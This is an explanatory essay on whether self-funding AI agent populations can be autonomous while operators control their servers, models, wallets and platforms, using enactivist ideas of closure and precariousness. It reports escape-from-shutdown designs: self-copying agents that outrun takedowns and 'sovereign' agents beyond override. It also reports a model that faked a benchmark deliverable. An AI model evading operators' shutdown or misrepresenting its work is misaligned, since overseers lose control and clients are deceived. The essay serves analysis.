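# Dependence on operator-run infrastructure and the autonomy of AI collectives

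## Why might AI agents that pay their own way still lack autonomy?

An AI agent is a program in which an AI model, usually a large language model, chooses actions and carries them out through other software. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes a loop in which the agent gathers information, acts, and observes the outcome. Whoever launches an agent usually pays for its computing, but engineers have begun to build agents meant to earn that money themselves. Whether this would make them autonomous is disputed, because other people still own the machines they run on.

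Suppose that a hundred AI agents sell small services online, such as translating manuals, fixing software bugs and answering routine letters. They pool their earnings to rent the servers they run on from a single hosting company. They earn more than they spend every month, and no person tells them what to do. Then someone at the hosting company decides to close their account. All hundred agents stop running that evening, although they still have money in the bank.

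The hosting company is an operator, a person or organisation that runs the hardware, models, accounts or markets that AI agents depend on. The hundred agents form an agent population, a group of AI agents that interact and share resources or descent, considered as one possible agent. *Conversable Complexity* (Najarro, Espeseth and colleagues, 2026) compares the members of such collectives to the cells of a body. Each cell or agent is complicated inside, but the behaviour of the whole depends mostly on how the parts interact.

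Dogariu and Pouwelse (2026), in *Self-replicating seedbox servers using programmable money*, describe EternalSeedBox, a close real counterpart to the imagined case. Each member of this fleet is a program on a rented server that shares freely licensed videos and holds its own Bitcoin wallet. Every twelve hours it checks its funds and may extend its lease, pay for a new server with a copy of the program on it, or do nothing. With less than two days of lease left, it sends its remaining money to the richest other member. The members follow fixed rules, so they are simpler than the imagined agents. Dogariu and Pouwelse ran the real code against replicas of the Bitcoin network and of SporeStack, the only marketplace the fleet rents from. On a lump sum of €10,000, the fleet grew to 33 servers and ran out of money on day 153. With simulated income, it kept 40 to 80 servers alive across 510 days,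 while 268 members started up and 190 shut down. The fleet outlasted many of its members, which is a reason to ask about the autonomy of the population as well as that of each program. The fleet lasts only while its income exceeds its rent, and even then it would fail if SporeStack refused to rent to it.

### What "autonomy" can mean

In engineering, autonomy usually means operational independence, which is acting without moment-to-moment human direction. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (2025) defines it as how far a designer intends an agent to operate without its user's involvement. *Defining AI Agents* (2026) takes a similar definition from the OECD, an intergovernmental organisation. This sense suits people who must decide how often an agent should stop and ask for approval. It does not depend on who pays, so an agent that works unattended all night on its owner's credit card has a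 good deal of operational independence.

Self-funding is different from autonomy. It means earning enough revenue to cover the cost of continued operation. *Self-Sovereign Agent* (Qu, Zhao et al., 2026) defines the control of resources separately from operational independence. It gives a break-even condition, E[R] ≥ C, where E[R] is an agent's expected revenue over some period and C is its total costs over the same period. These costs include running the model, outside tools, servers, payment fees and failed attempts. If the hundred agents spend $300 a day on the model, $40 on tools, $120 on servers, $10 on fees and $30 on failures, they fund themselves once their expected revenue reaches $500 a day.

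An agent can direct its own daily behaviour while earning almost nothing. *OpenLife* (Masumori, Doi and colleagues, 2026) describes about twelve weeks of activity by six language-model agents on the open internet. People created accounts and repaired failures but did not direct the agents' daily behaviour. The agents began with a fixed balance of $600, under a rule that running out meant the end. None earned enough to keep going, so the researchers switched to an allowance of $15 a day. The first income came on day 85, when a stranger paid $5 for one agent's book of essays.

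*The Agent Economy* (2026) argues that agents without money of their own remain dependent on human sponsors, and that rules for budgeting and reinvesting revenue would create "genuinely autonomous agents capable of self-maintenance". Self-maintenance here means paying bills, but philosophers of biology use the word for something more demanding.

Their sense of autonomy comes from enactivism, an approach in cognitive science that starts from how living things keep themselves going. Enactivists call a system organisationally autonomous if it is a network of precarious processes that keep one another going and so mark the system off as an individual. A process is precarious if it would run down without the others. In a bacterium, metabolism builds the membrane, and the membrane holds the metabolism together. *Defining Agency* (Barandiaran, Di Paolo and Rohde, 2009) connects the word "autonomous"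 with the Greek *autos* (self) and *nomos* (norm). An autonomous system produces a self, and with it a standard by which things can go well or badly for that self.

The opposite of autonomy in this sense is heteronomy, which means having one's boundaries, activity or norms set from outside. The contrast predates enactivism. Kant, as *Alignment, Agency and Autonomy in Frontier AI* (2025) recounts, defined autonomy as self-legislation, and a heteronomous will takes its law from elsewhere. Stapleton and Froese (2015), in *Is Collective Agency a Coherent Idea?*, give the example of a robot. An observer decides where the robot ends and its surroundings begin, and whether its movements count as a success. The robot is therefore heteronomous even when nobody is touching it or steering it remotely. Cuffari, Pérez-Verdugo and Barandiaran (2026), in *Incorporating Machine-Others*, call language models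 "by-definition heteronomous" too.

An AI agent that pays its own way is not obviously autonomous, because someone else may still set its most general aims. Qu and colleagues, for example, consider only agents that pursue high-level objectives specified by a developer, such as long-term survival or steady revenue.

Arguments about dependence often bring in a fourth idea without saying so: freedom from another's power. *When Autonomy Breaks* (2025) contrasts the autonomous person with the slave or prisoner, whose life another person controls. It recalls that slave owners in the American South defended slavery by pointing to supposedly happy slaves. That defence fails because the objection is to the owner's power over the slave, whether or not the slave is happy. Political philosophers in the republican tradition call being under such power "domination". Slavery does not remove organisational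 autonomy, however. A slave is a living organism with needs and aims of their own, and so is no less autonomous than the owner by the enactivist standard.

A very simple program might also be impossible to override without being autonomous. *Sovereign Agents* (Hu and Rong, 2026) discusses AI agents that nobody can override because they run on decentralised infrastructure, and describes this property as extending "beyond autonomy". Hyperdimensional's *on the loose*, a commentary on rogue agents, predicts "truly sovereign" agents that both pay for their own computing and have weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) stored in no single place where a human could shut them down. The hundred agents also pay for their own computing, but one email can still stop them.

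### Three conditions for agency

Barandiaran and colleagues start from an ordinary description of an agent as a system that does something by itself, according to certain goals or norms, in a particular environment. This sense of "agent" is stricter than the one in "AI agent", and plenty of software would not meet it. They derive from it three conditions for agency, each necessary and together sufficient, all of which a bacterium swimming towards sugar meets.

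- Individuality: the system marks itself off from its surroundings, as the bacterium does by making and repairing its own membrane and the chemistry inside it.
- Interactional asymmetry: the system is an active source of changes in its dealings with its surroundings, as the bacterium is when it alters the rotation of its flagella instead of merely drifting.
- Normativity: the system regulates those dealings by norms that arise from its own needs, as the bacterium does in seeking the sugar without which its metabolism would stop.

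The conditions apply to a particular exchange between a system and its environment, so the same creature may be an agent in one exchange and not in another. A person with Parkinson's disease is an individual and the source of their own tremor, but the tremor is not an action because it follows no norm of theirs. Barandiaran and colleagues count a kitten warming up against its mother as an individual, because it produces and repairs its own body. The warmth satisfies one of the kitten's own norms, but the kitten is not the agent of the warming because its mother drives that exchange. It is still an individual when she helps it, and it lacks agency only over the help itself.

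Dependence counts most against AI systems on the condition of individuality. In *Transforming Agency*, Barandiaran and Almendros (2024) assessed language models like ChatGPT against the three conditions and concluded that they fall decisively short. They argue that an individual must produce or at least sustain itself, whereas a language model relies on human intervention and tools for its existence and upkeep, and operates in an environment fixed in advance. This matters because Barandiaran and colleagues treat individuality as a precondition of the other two conditions, since norms must belong to a self.

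Normativity is threatened when the supplier also sets the aims. Barandiaran and Almendros object that a model's training follows a loss function, a measure of error that lies wholly outside the model's own operations. They add that ChatGPT runs no risk of breaking down if it does badly. This second objection applies less well to the hundred agents, which will soon stop running if they stop earning. Interactional asymmetry seems the least threatened of the three. Unlike a bare chatbot, which waits for a prompt, the hundred agents look for customers and rent servers unprompted. Barandiaran and Almendros themselves allow that memory, tools and planning software can partly free a model from merely reacting. Their verdict is stronger for a model maintained entirely by other people than for a population that arranges and pays for part of its own upkeep.

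### The objection and the usual reply

The objection from dependence has four premises.

1. An agent population needs computing hardware, electricity and markets in order to keep going.
2. People supply these things.
3. The people who supply them can withdraw them at will.
4. Whatever exists at another's will is not autonomous.

The population is therefore not autonomous, however much it earns. Qu and colleagues accept the factual part of this argument for agents that have broken even but cannot yet copy themselves elsewhere. Such an agent still runs on a particular host or account, and anyone who can shut that down can disable the agent, however much money it has. They call this the "choke point".

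Barandiaran and Almendros reach a similar conclusion with a shorter argument. It relies only on the fact that outsiders maintain the system and the claim that a system maintained by others has not made itself an individual. It applies even if nobody threatens to stop the upkeep, whereas the four-premise objection also depends on the supplier's ability to decide whether to continue.

Whether premise 4 is plausible depends on what kind of autonomy it means. If it means operational independence or self-funding, it is false, because the hundred agents ran their own affairs until the email arrived. If it means freedom from another's power, it is nearly true by definition, but then the conclusion amounts to little more than that operators have power over the population. The contested reading is the enactivist one, on which a supplier's power to end a system prevents that system from being a self-maintaining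 individual with its own norms, and this claim needs an argument.

The standard reply is that every organism also depends on things it did not make, as a bacterium depends on the sugar it swims towards. Stapleton and Froese point to certain bacteria that live inside other organisms, in surroundings so stable and well stocked that they can survive without moving to find food. Barandiaran and colleagues include dependence in their definition of an autonomous system, which is "open" and relies on conditions that in turn rely on its environment. They add that a self-defined identity is "inevitably tied to a web of necessary relations". If needing outside supplies ruled out autonomy, it would rule out the bacterium, which is the model case of an autonomous system. Masumori and colleagues take a similar view of their own agents, whose persistence depends on budgets, platforms, human oversight and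 recognition by other agents. They describe this persistence as "routed through enabling relations", where one process enables another if the second stops when the first does.

Someone who gives this reply can grant the first three premises but denies premise 4, at least where "autonomous" has its enactivist meaning. A bacterium in a laboratory dish also depends on a supplier, a technician who could throw the dish away at any time, yet it keeps making its membrane. The objector can grant that organisms need things they did not make, but will dispute the comparison because a hosting company can decide to cut off supply, whereas sugar can only run out. On this view, premise 3 identifies a difference between an operator and an ordinary environment, and premise 4 explains why that difference matters.

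Premise 3 also has critics, mostly people who think about how to build such systems. Qu and colleagues describe agents that copy themselves to new hosts faster than anyone can take the old ones down, and Hu and Rong point to infrastructure that no one can override. If either arrangement worked, the hosting company could close one account and the rest of the population would keep running. This objection doesn't depend on whether AI agents resemble bacteria.

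## What do operators supply to self-funding agents, and what can they withdraw?

The hosting company that closed the hundred agents' account controlled only one of the things they needed. They also needed electricity, chips, a language model, accounts on other companies' websites, a way to take payment, customers, and a legal way to hold people to their promises. Different people control each of these. A supplier can also withdraw support without shutting the agents down, by raising its price or changing its terms so that they run at a loss.

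| What agents need | Who controls it | What withdrawal looks like |
|---|---|---|
| Electricity | Power companies and the data centre | The power fails, or the rent goes up |
| Chips | The data centre that owns them, and governments that restrict their sale or use | The owner switches the machines off or rents them to someone else |
| Hosting | The hosting company | It closes the account or changes its terms |
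| Access to a model | The company that runs the model | It blocks the account, raises the price or retires the model |
| Accounts and identity | The websites that agents work through | A site suspends the account or demands proof of identity |
| Payment | Banks and card companies, or whoever holds the key to a crypto wallet | A bank freezes the money, or the key holder spends it |
| Customers | Buyers, and the marketplaces where they shop | Buyers go elsewhere, or a marketplace bans automated sellers |
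| Legal protection | Legislatures and courts | Nobody enforces the agents' agreements |

Agents seldom buy electricity or chips directly. They rent servers, and the rent covers the cost of both. *The Agent Economy* proposes that chip owners list their spare capacity on a blockchain, a public ledger that many computers maintain together. Agents would bid for that capacity and buy electricity directly from producers. They would have more sellers to choose from, but the sellers would still own the chips and generators.

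Losing access to its model can stop an agent, just as losing its server can. Many agents send each question to a company that runs the model, and pay by the amount of text sent and received. If that company blocks them, their other software keeps running but can't choose its next action. Governments can also interrupt access. 新智元's *AI打工大排行* (2026), a report in the Chinese technology press, describes a test of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 that US export controls interrupted after 218 of its 240 tasks.

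To sell anything, the agents also need accounts on websites that other people run. Qu and colleagues attribute many of the risks that working agents face to these platforms, which can suspend an account, limit how often a program may use the service, or change their policies. They also suggest deliberate friction as a form of regulation, such as tests only a human should pass. An agent that failed such a test would lose its customers on that site, even though its server and model still worked.

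Banks ask for government identification, which no agent has, so developers tend to give agents a crypto wallet. The wallet is a secret key that lets whoever holds it spend money on a blockchain. It doesn't require anyone's approval, though someone still decides who holds the key. Qu and colleagues describe three arrangements for agents that have copies of themselves running. Each copy may keep its own wallet, all of them may share one that the developer set up, or each may keep a private wallet and pay the developer part of its surplus as a kind of tax. With a shared wallet, the developer can hold back the whole population by withdrawing the money. Qu and colleagues expect the shared and taxed arrangements to appear first because developers profit from them.

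Agents have very little legal protection to lose. *The Agent Economy* points out that an agent has no legal status of its own, and that forming a company around it only makes it dependent on the company's human directors or beneficiaries instead. If the hosting company kept the hundred agents' prepaid rent, only a person or company behind them could sue. Qu and colleagues consider giving agents a limited legal status, like a corporation's, so that they could be sued, fined and required to carry insurance. This status would give an agent a place in court, but it would also add another party able to stop it, because the authorities could freeze or seize its funds.

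### The break-even condition

Qu and colleagues describe four levels of independence from a human sponsor. A Level 1 agent can browse the web and run code, but its sponsor supplies the accounts, computing and means of payment, and can shut it down by revoking its credentials. The OpenLife agents, which ran on an allowance from the researchers, fit this description. A Level 2 agent controls its own money and earns enough to cover its costs. Levels 3 and 4 add the ability to continue on other hosts and to revise its own methods as conditions change.

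An agent reaches Level 2 when it meets the break-even condition, in which Qu and colleagues divide the operating cost, C_op, into five parts:

E[R] ≥ C_op = C_inf + C_tool + C_cloud + C_tx + C_retry

C_inf is the cost of inference (running the model), and the other terms cover tools, cloud servers, transaction fees and retries, in that order.

Suppose an agent earns $20 a day and spends $19 of it: $12 on inference, $3 on cloud servers, $2 on tools, $0.50 on fees and $1.50 on retries. It saves $1 a day, so after 110 days it has $110.

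Then the company that runs the model doubles its price. Inference now costs $24 a day, total costs rise to $31, and the agent loses $11 a day. Its $110 in savings will last ten days, or slightly less because retries also use inference. During that time the agent can look for a cheaper model, raise its own prices or drop its least profitable work. If the hosting company closes the account instead, the agent stops the same day, and its savings can't keep it running. Qu and colleagues find this choke point in every Level 2 agent.

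E[R] is an average, so an agent can meet the condition and still go bankrupt. Suppose an agent has the same $19 of daily costs and the same $110 in savings, but each day has a one-in-thirty chance of getting a job that pays $600. Its expected revenue is still $20 a day, but its savings cover only five full days of costs. The chance of finding no work in five days is (29/30)⁵, or about 84%, so it will probably run out of money before its first job.

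A population can protect its members against this kind of bad luck by pooling their savings and earnings. Among a hundred such agents, some will almost certainly find work within five days, and their income will help pay for the others. A long enough slump could still ruin them all, and pooling doesn't protect them from the hosting company if all hundred rent from it through one account.

### Spore.fun, a population that breeds and pays rent

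Among projects that have run in real markets, Spore.fun comes closest to a population of AI agents that breeds and funds itself. Marvin Tong and the team at Phala Network, which rents out computing power, launched it in December 2024. *Spore in the Wild* (Hu and Rong, 2025) studies the project from January to April 2025, using 17,214 posts by the original agent, the agents' blockchain transactions, and two interviews with the developers.

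Each Spore.fun agent starts by issuing a meme coin, a cryptocurrency that people buy mostly as a joke or a gamble, and then posts on the social network X to attract buyers. From its treasury, the agent pays rent to Phala, whose servers run it. If the coin reaches a valuation of $500,000, counting every coin that could ever exist at the current price, the agent may reproduce. It copies its settings, with some random changes, into one or more children, which each issue their own coin. An agent that misses the target by its deadline, for example 14 days, shuts itself down, and any money left goes into a common fund. According to *A hybrid marketplace of ideas* (2025), people who hold a parent's coin also vote on the characteristics and purpose of its children.

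The original agent had two children, Adam and Eve. Six agents followed in the third generation, four in the fourth and one in the fifth. By 18 May 2025, only the original of these fourteen agents was still running. Its coin had a market value of $1.1 million, and its wallet held $114,072.

That wallet would pay the $19-a-day agent's bills for more than sixteen years, but it is weak evidence of a steady income. An agent cannot spend the full market value of its coins, because selling many at once would push down the price. Hu and Rong also give no running costs, so their study doesn't show whether the survivor was breaking even. Its buyers were mostly speculating rather than paying for a service, and Hu and Rong found that public excitement could matter more to a new agent's early prospects than anything in its code. The coins of Adam and Eve drew large sums almost at once, during what one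 developer remembered as a very hot market.

The same market nearly ended the project. Traders and trading bots known as snipers watched the wallets that paid for new launches and bought up each new coin the moment it appeared. This shut out ordinary buyers and left the new agent without a working market for its coin. The developers wrote a patch that spread the money over seven possible launches and kept the one that snipers had touched least. Legitimate users complained, so the developers wrote another patch, which launched coins at random in several stages and announced only those whose early buyers looked genuine.

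The patches make it hard to accept Phala's claim that agents on Spore.fun "evolve without human intervention". Hu and Rong call the patches crucial to the survival of later generations, and ask whether agents that need such protection are really evolving in the wild.

People outside the project also influenced the agents. Adam and Eve had identical code, but after two weeks of separate conversations on X, Adam rejected human-interaction features for its descendants while Eve welcomed them. Hu and Rong attribute this to the agents' different stored memories and to chance in the language model, and reject the idea that either agent had intentions of its own. Internet trolls also exploited the agents' memory by repeating an insult until an agent began to echo it.

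Spore.fun also had several operators who could shut it down or severely limit it. Its agents ran in a protected part of the processor that hides a program's code and keys even from the machine's owner, but they still needed X to reach buyers. X limits each account to 2,400 posts a day, requires a verified phone number from accounts that post through its developer tools, and introduced a policy against "inauthentic" accounts in April 2025. The developers also had a kill switch. Hu and Rong call these overlapping powers "stacked veto points" because any one operator can stop an agent, even if the others support it.

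### What agents can earn from ordinary work

Speculators may stop buying coins at any time, so it matters whether agents could support themselves by working for ordinary customers instead. The best test of this is the Remote Labor Index, which the Center for AI Safety and Scale AI created from real freelance projects in fields such as architecture, animation and data analysis. Human judges compare each agent's work with a professional's and decide whether a reasonable client would accept it.

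The best score rose from 2.5% of projects in October 2025 to 16.1% in July 2026, according to Clark (2026) in *Import AI 464*. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* now lists the model that scored 16.1%, Claude Fable 5, at 15.8%, compared with 8.3% for Claude Opus 4.8 and 6.3% for GPT-5.5.

新智元 values the 240 projects at a little over $144,000 in total, or about $600 each. At that average, an agent that succeeded 15.8% of the time and received nothing for its failures would earn about $95 per attempt. The evaluators allowed Fable 5 to spend up to $150 on each project. An agent that always spent the full allowance would lose about $55 per attempt, while one that kept its average cost below $95 would make a profit. At the 2.5% success rate of October 2025, revenue would have been only $15 per attempt. By this rough calculation, self-funding through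 freelance work was far-fetched then but now depends on keeping costs down.

An agent could improve its odds by taking only the jobs it does well, but it would need to know which those are. The Center for AI Safety built an advanced AI agent to judge work and tuned it until it matched human verdicts on older models. This automated judge then accepted 18.8% of the work by Opus 4.8, while human judges accepted 8.3%. In one architecture project, GPT-5.5 had used an image generator to fake a picture of a bathroom that it was supposed to render from its own 3D model. A judge had to open the 3D file to notice. An agent that relied on a judge like this to forecast its income would expect clients to pay for more than twice as much work as they were willing to.

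Newer models probably do better than the July scores suggest. In *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) tested AI systems on regular tasks at the research group Epoch AI, including graphic design and planning research projects. The best two, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, scored 65% on average in October 2026. However, that score is the share of points earned on a marking scheme, and a client may pay nothing for a design that is only two-thirds complete.

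Doing the work is also only part of running a business. *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?* (Brand and Burnham, 2026) reviews the Remote Labor Index and two similar tests, and criticizes their tasks for being well defined and relatively self-contained. An agent taking the Remote Labor Index receives a written brief and the client's files. The hundred agents would also have to find the client, agree on a price, and get paid.

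Evidence of actual income is much thinner. Qu and colleagues cite an agent that published more than 2,000 blog posts and earned about $200 in a week, or roughly ten cents a post. The agent broke even only if each post cost no more than that to write and publish. They also mention Truth Terminal, a chatbot with its own wallet and social media account. Hu and Rong report that it obtained $50,000 in Bitcoin from the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen. That would cover a small agent's costs for years, but money from a single backer is closer to sponsorship than to trade. One of the OpenLife agents did make a sale, when a stranger bought a book from it.

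Agents might sell to one another, but demand there looks weak too. Ye and co-authors (2026) studied EvoMap, a network on which agents publish material for other agents to reuse. Their data cover 128,000 agents and 1.5 million published items, and 98% of the items were never reused. Reuse doesn't measure revenue directly, but an agent selling its output on such a network would be competing with a large stock of unused items.

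Agents can now spend money sensibly. *Import AI 481* (Clark, 2026) describes FrontierML, a set of 21 machine-learning tasks in which each agent receives $10, $50 or $200 to buy computing and data. Stronger agents reliably produced better results when they had more to spend. An agent with a limited budget needs this skill, but the tasks do not require it to earn the money back.

Running an agent is also getting cheaper. Qu and colleagues cite the model MiniMax M2.5, whose developer reports an operating cost of about a dollar an hour in some configurations. Even at that price, an agent running all day would need to earn about $24 to break even on operating costs. Further price cuts would lower C_op, but the agent's competitors would pay less too and could undercut it, so its margin would grow by less than the saving. Qu and colleagues also expect agents to push down pay for standardised digital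 work, which would reduce the revenue of any agent selling it.

Qu and colleagues conclude that there is still limited evidence of agents supporting themselves for long periods in realistic conditions. They also argue that an agent could survive on one profitable niche or on occasional good periods. This seems right, provided the agent has enough savings to last through the bad periods. The failures so far are therefore a poor reason to think that self-funding is impossible, and the objection from dependence should not rest on them.

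### The dispute over wallets

*The Agent Economy* argues that agents remain tools as long as they need human intermediaries to trade, and it gives three reasons why blockchains could provide "genuine agent autonomy". First, anyone who can generate a pair of cryptographic keys can take part, so an agent needs no passport or bank account. Second, a smart contract, which is a program on the blockchain, can hold a buyer's payment and release it when the seller proves that the work is complete, so neither side needs a court. Third, blockchain fees can be low enough for payments of a fraction of a cent, whereas a card company might charge 30 cents plus a percentage.

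In *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto*, Allen, Anchuri and colleagues (2026) list the idea that a crypto wallet makes an AI agent autonomous among five common misconceptions about the two technologies. They distinguish "intelligence autonomy", the ability to act on perception, learning and experience instead of fixed rules, from "execution autonomy", which is resistance to tampering, censorship and shutdown. A wallet provides automation by letting the agent trade and pay without waiting for a person to approve each transaction, but it does not make the agent more intelligent or stop an administrator from switching off the server. Allen and colleagues add that programs can also do much of this through ordinary financial companies.

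A blockchain can process an agent's payment on the same terms as a human's, and its payments are harder to censor. An agent that no bank will accept might be unable to earn anything without one. *The Agent Economy* is therefore right that a wallet can free an agent from one kind of intermediary.

The paper overstates what follows from giving an agent a crypto wallet. Its own plan starts with hardware and energy because an agent cannot run without them, and it accepts that an agent's goals must come from outside. A wallet changes neither fact. It also doesn't help determine whether agents have organisational autonomy, since a system could pay all its bills automatically without its processes keeping one another going. If the hundred agents had kept their earnings in a crypto wallet, no bank could have frozen the money, but the hosting company could still have closed their account.

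## How can a system be self-maintaining and still need its surroundings?

Enactivists hold that a system can have organisational autonomy and still depend on outsiders. If they are right, the hosting company's power over the hundred agents does not show that the agents lack such autonomy. The enactivist definition of autonomy began as an account of the living cell.

### From the cell to autonomy in general

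In the early 1970s the Chilean biologists Humberto Maturana and Francisco Varela coined the word "autopoiesis", from the Greek for self-production, to describe what a cell does. A cell takes in nutrients, gives off waste and replaces its own molecules, and so keeps regenerating the same organisation. A car factory also takes in raw materials, but it uses them to make cars rather than to produce itself.

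Varela generalised the idea in *Principles of Biological Autonomy* (1979). *Living Systems* (Villalobos and Ward, 2015) quotes his definition of an autonomous system as one whose processes depend on one another to arise and continue, make the system a unity, and determine how it can interact with its environment. The definition does not mention chemistry. According to *The Enactive Approach* (Di Paolo and Thompson, 2012), Varela found a similar organisation in the nervous and immune systems, and hinted that conversations might have it too.

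A system can be autonomous in this general sense without a membrane. *Making sense of sense making* (2012) explains that autopoiesis requires a network to produce itself as a spatially bounded system, which a cell does but a nervous system or an insect colony does not. Agents running on scattered servers would therefore not fail the enactivist test merely because they lack a physical boundary.

### Stopping a process to see what else stops

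Di Paolo and Thompson turn the definition into a procedure. A scientist chooses some processes to observe, interferes with them one at a time, and records what happens to the others. Some interventions only alter another process. For example, changing the setting on a thermostat makes a room warmer or cooler without ending temperature regulation. Unplugging the air conditioner ends the regulation, which reveals an enabling relation. Whenever stopping process A also stops process B, the scientist draws an arrow from A to B.

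The scientist then looks for a set of processes in which each one receives an arrow from another member and sends an arrow to another member. In symbols, a set N has operational closure if, for every process P in N, there are other processes Q and R in N such that

Q → P and P → R

Q and R may be the same process, so two processes are enough. Di Paolo and Thompson's example is a cell's membrane and metabolism. Without the membrane, the cell's catalysts would drift apart, and the reactions that depend on them would slow greatly or stop, so an arrow runs from the membrane to metabolism. Another arrow runs from metabolism to the membrane, because metabolism makes the components that repair the membrane.

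The loop in a cell exists whether or not anyone looks for it. The scientist's choices affect what the diagram contains, so someone who never looked at the membrane would miss the loop. Finding more arrows can only show that the network is larger than it first seemed. The robot that Stapleton and Froese describe is different, because an observer has to decide its limits.

A closed system can still depend on its surroundings. A plant needs light to photosynthesise, so an arrow runs from the sun to the plant. No arrow runs back, because the sun would shine without any plants. The sun is therefore outside the closed set, but each of the plant's own processes still has arrows to and from others in the set. Arrows can also run outwards without returning. A tree holds up a bird's nest, for example, but would survive if the nest fell.

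The definition allows any number of arrows from outside. It would exclude a collection of processes with no arrows between them, such as a row of lamps that all depend on the same socket but not on one another.

### Precariousness and the removal test

Operational closure alone is too easy to achieve. A computer grid can have it if each square takes the colour of most of its neighbours. When every square is white, the squares keep one another white, and their dependencies form a closed network. Di Paolo and Thompson regard this sort of closure as trivial, so they add a second requirement, precariousness. A process in a closed network is precarious if it would stop or run down without the enabling relations the network provides.

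The arrows alone don't show whether a process is precarious. An arrow means that one process stops when another does, but this holds only in particular circumstances, and removing the network changes those circumstances. A process may have several sources of support, some of which would be enough without the rest, and the scientist may not have found them all. The removal test therefore removes the support of the whole network while leaving all outside support in place. If the process carries on through outside support alone, it is not precarious.

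Suppose that a technician adds sugar every day to the bacterium's laboratory dish. The membrane is still precarious, because it would decay if the bacterium's metabolism stopped, even if the sugar kept arriving. Sugar alone cannot repair a membrane. Now suppose that the technician also installs a device that patches the membrane with ready-made molecules. The membrane is no longer precarious, because the device would keep it whole if metabolism stopped. This is true even if metabolism does most of the repairs while it is running.

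The amount of outside support therefore matters less than what the support does. Sugar helps the membrane only through the bacterium's metabolism, whereas the device could replace that metabolism. A system can receive any amount of sugar and remain autonomous, but each device that could take over one of its processes weakens its claim to autonomy. Awkwardly, installing the device changes the test's result for the membrane before anything in the bacterium has changed, so autonomy depends partly on what the surroundings would do if the system failed.

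Precariousness also explains why an autonomous system must need its surroundings. Each of its processes would tend to stop if the others did not keep it going. Di Paolo and Thompson say the system must constantly "buy time" against the decay of its own parts, which takes energy and matter from outside. On this account, a system that needed nothing would not be precarious and so could not be autonomous. Enactivists can therefore answer the objection from dependence by arguing that autonomy requires dependence, which is a stronger claim than that organisms happen to need food.

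The word "precarious" can still mean several things. Beer and Di Paolo (2023), in *The theoretical foundations of enaction*, distinguish systemic, processual and thermodynamic fragility. They illustrate all three with a glider in the Game of Life, a grid program in which each square switches on or off according to its neighbours. The glider is a pattern of five "on" squares that recreates its own shape every four steps, one square further along a diagonal. An "on" square switches off if fewer than two neighbours are on, so it cannot last alone. The removal test most directly concerns this processual fragility, since it checks what happens to one process without the others. An organism's need for fuel is a separate, thermodynamic matter.

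### Closure of constraints

Di Paolo and Thompson draw the same kind of arrow for sunlight, which a plant uses up, as for a membrane, which stays in place while reactions take place inside it. In theoretical biology, Montévil and Mossio (2015), in *Biological organisation as closure of constraints*, separate the two. They start from the idea of a constraint, a structure that channels a process without being used up by it. More exactly, C is a constraint on a process in which A becomes B, at a timescale τ, if two conditions hold:

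1. A becomes B differently when C acts on the process.
2. The features of C that make this difference stay the same, at timescale τ, while A becomes B.

Blood vessels meet both conditions. They carry oxygen close to every cell, whereas without them it would only diffuse through the body. Their shape stays the same while oxygen travels from the lungs, although the body remodels them over longer periods. An enzyme also meets both conditions, because it speeds up a reaction by binding to the molecules involved, then returns to its original form and decays only later. The sugar an enzyme helps digest is not a constraint on its own digestion, because the reaction uses it up.

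Constraints wear out, so something has to renew them. Constraint C₁ depends on constraint C₂ if C₂ channels a process that produces the features C₁ needs to function. In a cell, ribosomes make an enzyme by joining amino acids in the order that messenger RNA specifies. Neither the ribosomes nor the messenger RNA becomes part of the enzyme, so both are constraints on its production, and the enzyme depends on both.

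A set of constraints has closure if each one depends directly on at least one other in the set, and at least one other depends on it. Montévil and Mossio add that it must be impossible to split the set into two sets that each have closure, because otherwise two unrelated bacteria would count as one system.

The word "directly" also matters. It means that no step comes between the process that the supporting constraint channels and the feature that it helps to maintain. Montévil and Mossio imagine a group in which some people hunt and others cook. Everyone benefits from the hunting, but other processes have to follow before it helps maintain anyone's body. Montévil and Mossio suggest that such a group is several closed systems that help one another, not a single closed system. The directness condition makes their standard harder for a collective to meet than Di Paolo and Thompson's, which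 only requires that one process stop when another does.

The distinction between constraints and what they channel explains how a system can maintain itself on supplies from elsewhere. No system can create energy, so any system that uses it, whether a steam engine or a cell, must eventually get more from outside. The engine's cylinder channels expanding steam to push a piston, but the engine never builds or repairs its cylinder. A cell uses some of the energy passing through it to rebuild the enzymes and membranes that channel that energy. Montévil and Mossio take this contrast from the biologist Stuart Kauffman, who described a cycle in which constraints make work possible and work renews the constraints.

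Some constraints may be external too. Montévil and Mossio write that closure "should be clearly distinguished from independence", and their diagram includes a constraint that helps maintain the closed set although nothing in the set maintains it. The laboratory dish, for instance, holds the bacterium's food in place, but the bacterium does nothing to maintain the dish. Closure requires a set of constraints inside the system that renew one another, but the system need not renew everything it relies on.

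This account also excludes some loops that look self-maintaining. Seawater evaporates, forms clouds, falls as rain and returns to the sea by river. Montévil and Mossio deny that this is closure, because clouds, rain and rivers turn into one another without acting as constraints on one another. The sun and the ground set the conditions for the cycle, but the cycle does not produce them. Rubin, Roli and colleagues (2026) write in *Genealogies of organizational closure* that people often confuse closure with chemical cycles, feedback loops and self-organisation. A thermostat, for example, has feedback but cannot replace its own worn-out sensor.

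### Why closure takes time

López-Díaz and Gershenson (2026), in *A Matter of Time*, define autonomy as "internal regeneration of constitutive constraints under material openness". Constitutive constraints are those that make up the system, and material openness means taking in energy and matter that the system does not make itself. The definition includes outside supply as a normal condition of autonomy.

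López-Díaz and Gershenson emphasise that constraints act, decay and get renewed at different speeds. They build on a result from Montévil and Mossio, which a loop of three constraints can illustrate. Suppose that C₂ maintains C₁, C₃ maintains C₂, and C₁ maintains C₃. Let τ₁, τ₂ and τ₃ be the timescales on which the three constraints act. The system renews C₁ on the timescale on which C₂ acts, and so on round the loop. The differences between the timescale on which each constraint acts and the one on which the system renews it must then add up to zero:

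(τ₁ − τ₂) + (τ₂ − τ₃) + (τ₃ − τ₁) = 0

Unless all three timescales are equal, at least one constraint acts more slowly than the process that renews it, and at least one acts faster. Both kinds occur in the body. A typical enzyme does its work faster than the cell can make a new one. Alkaline phosphatase, an enzyme that helps bone harden, acts on a process that is slower than the enzyme's own production.

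Nobody can therefore establish closure by watching a system briefly. A machine may run for months on parts it never repairs and look as stable as an organism that constantly rebuilds itself. The difference appears only once the parts wear out.

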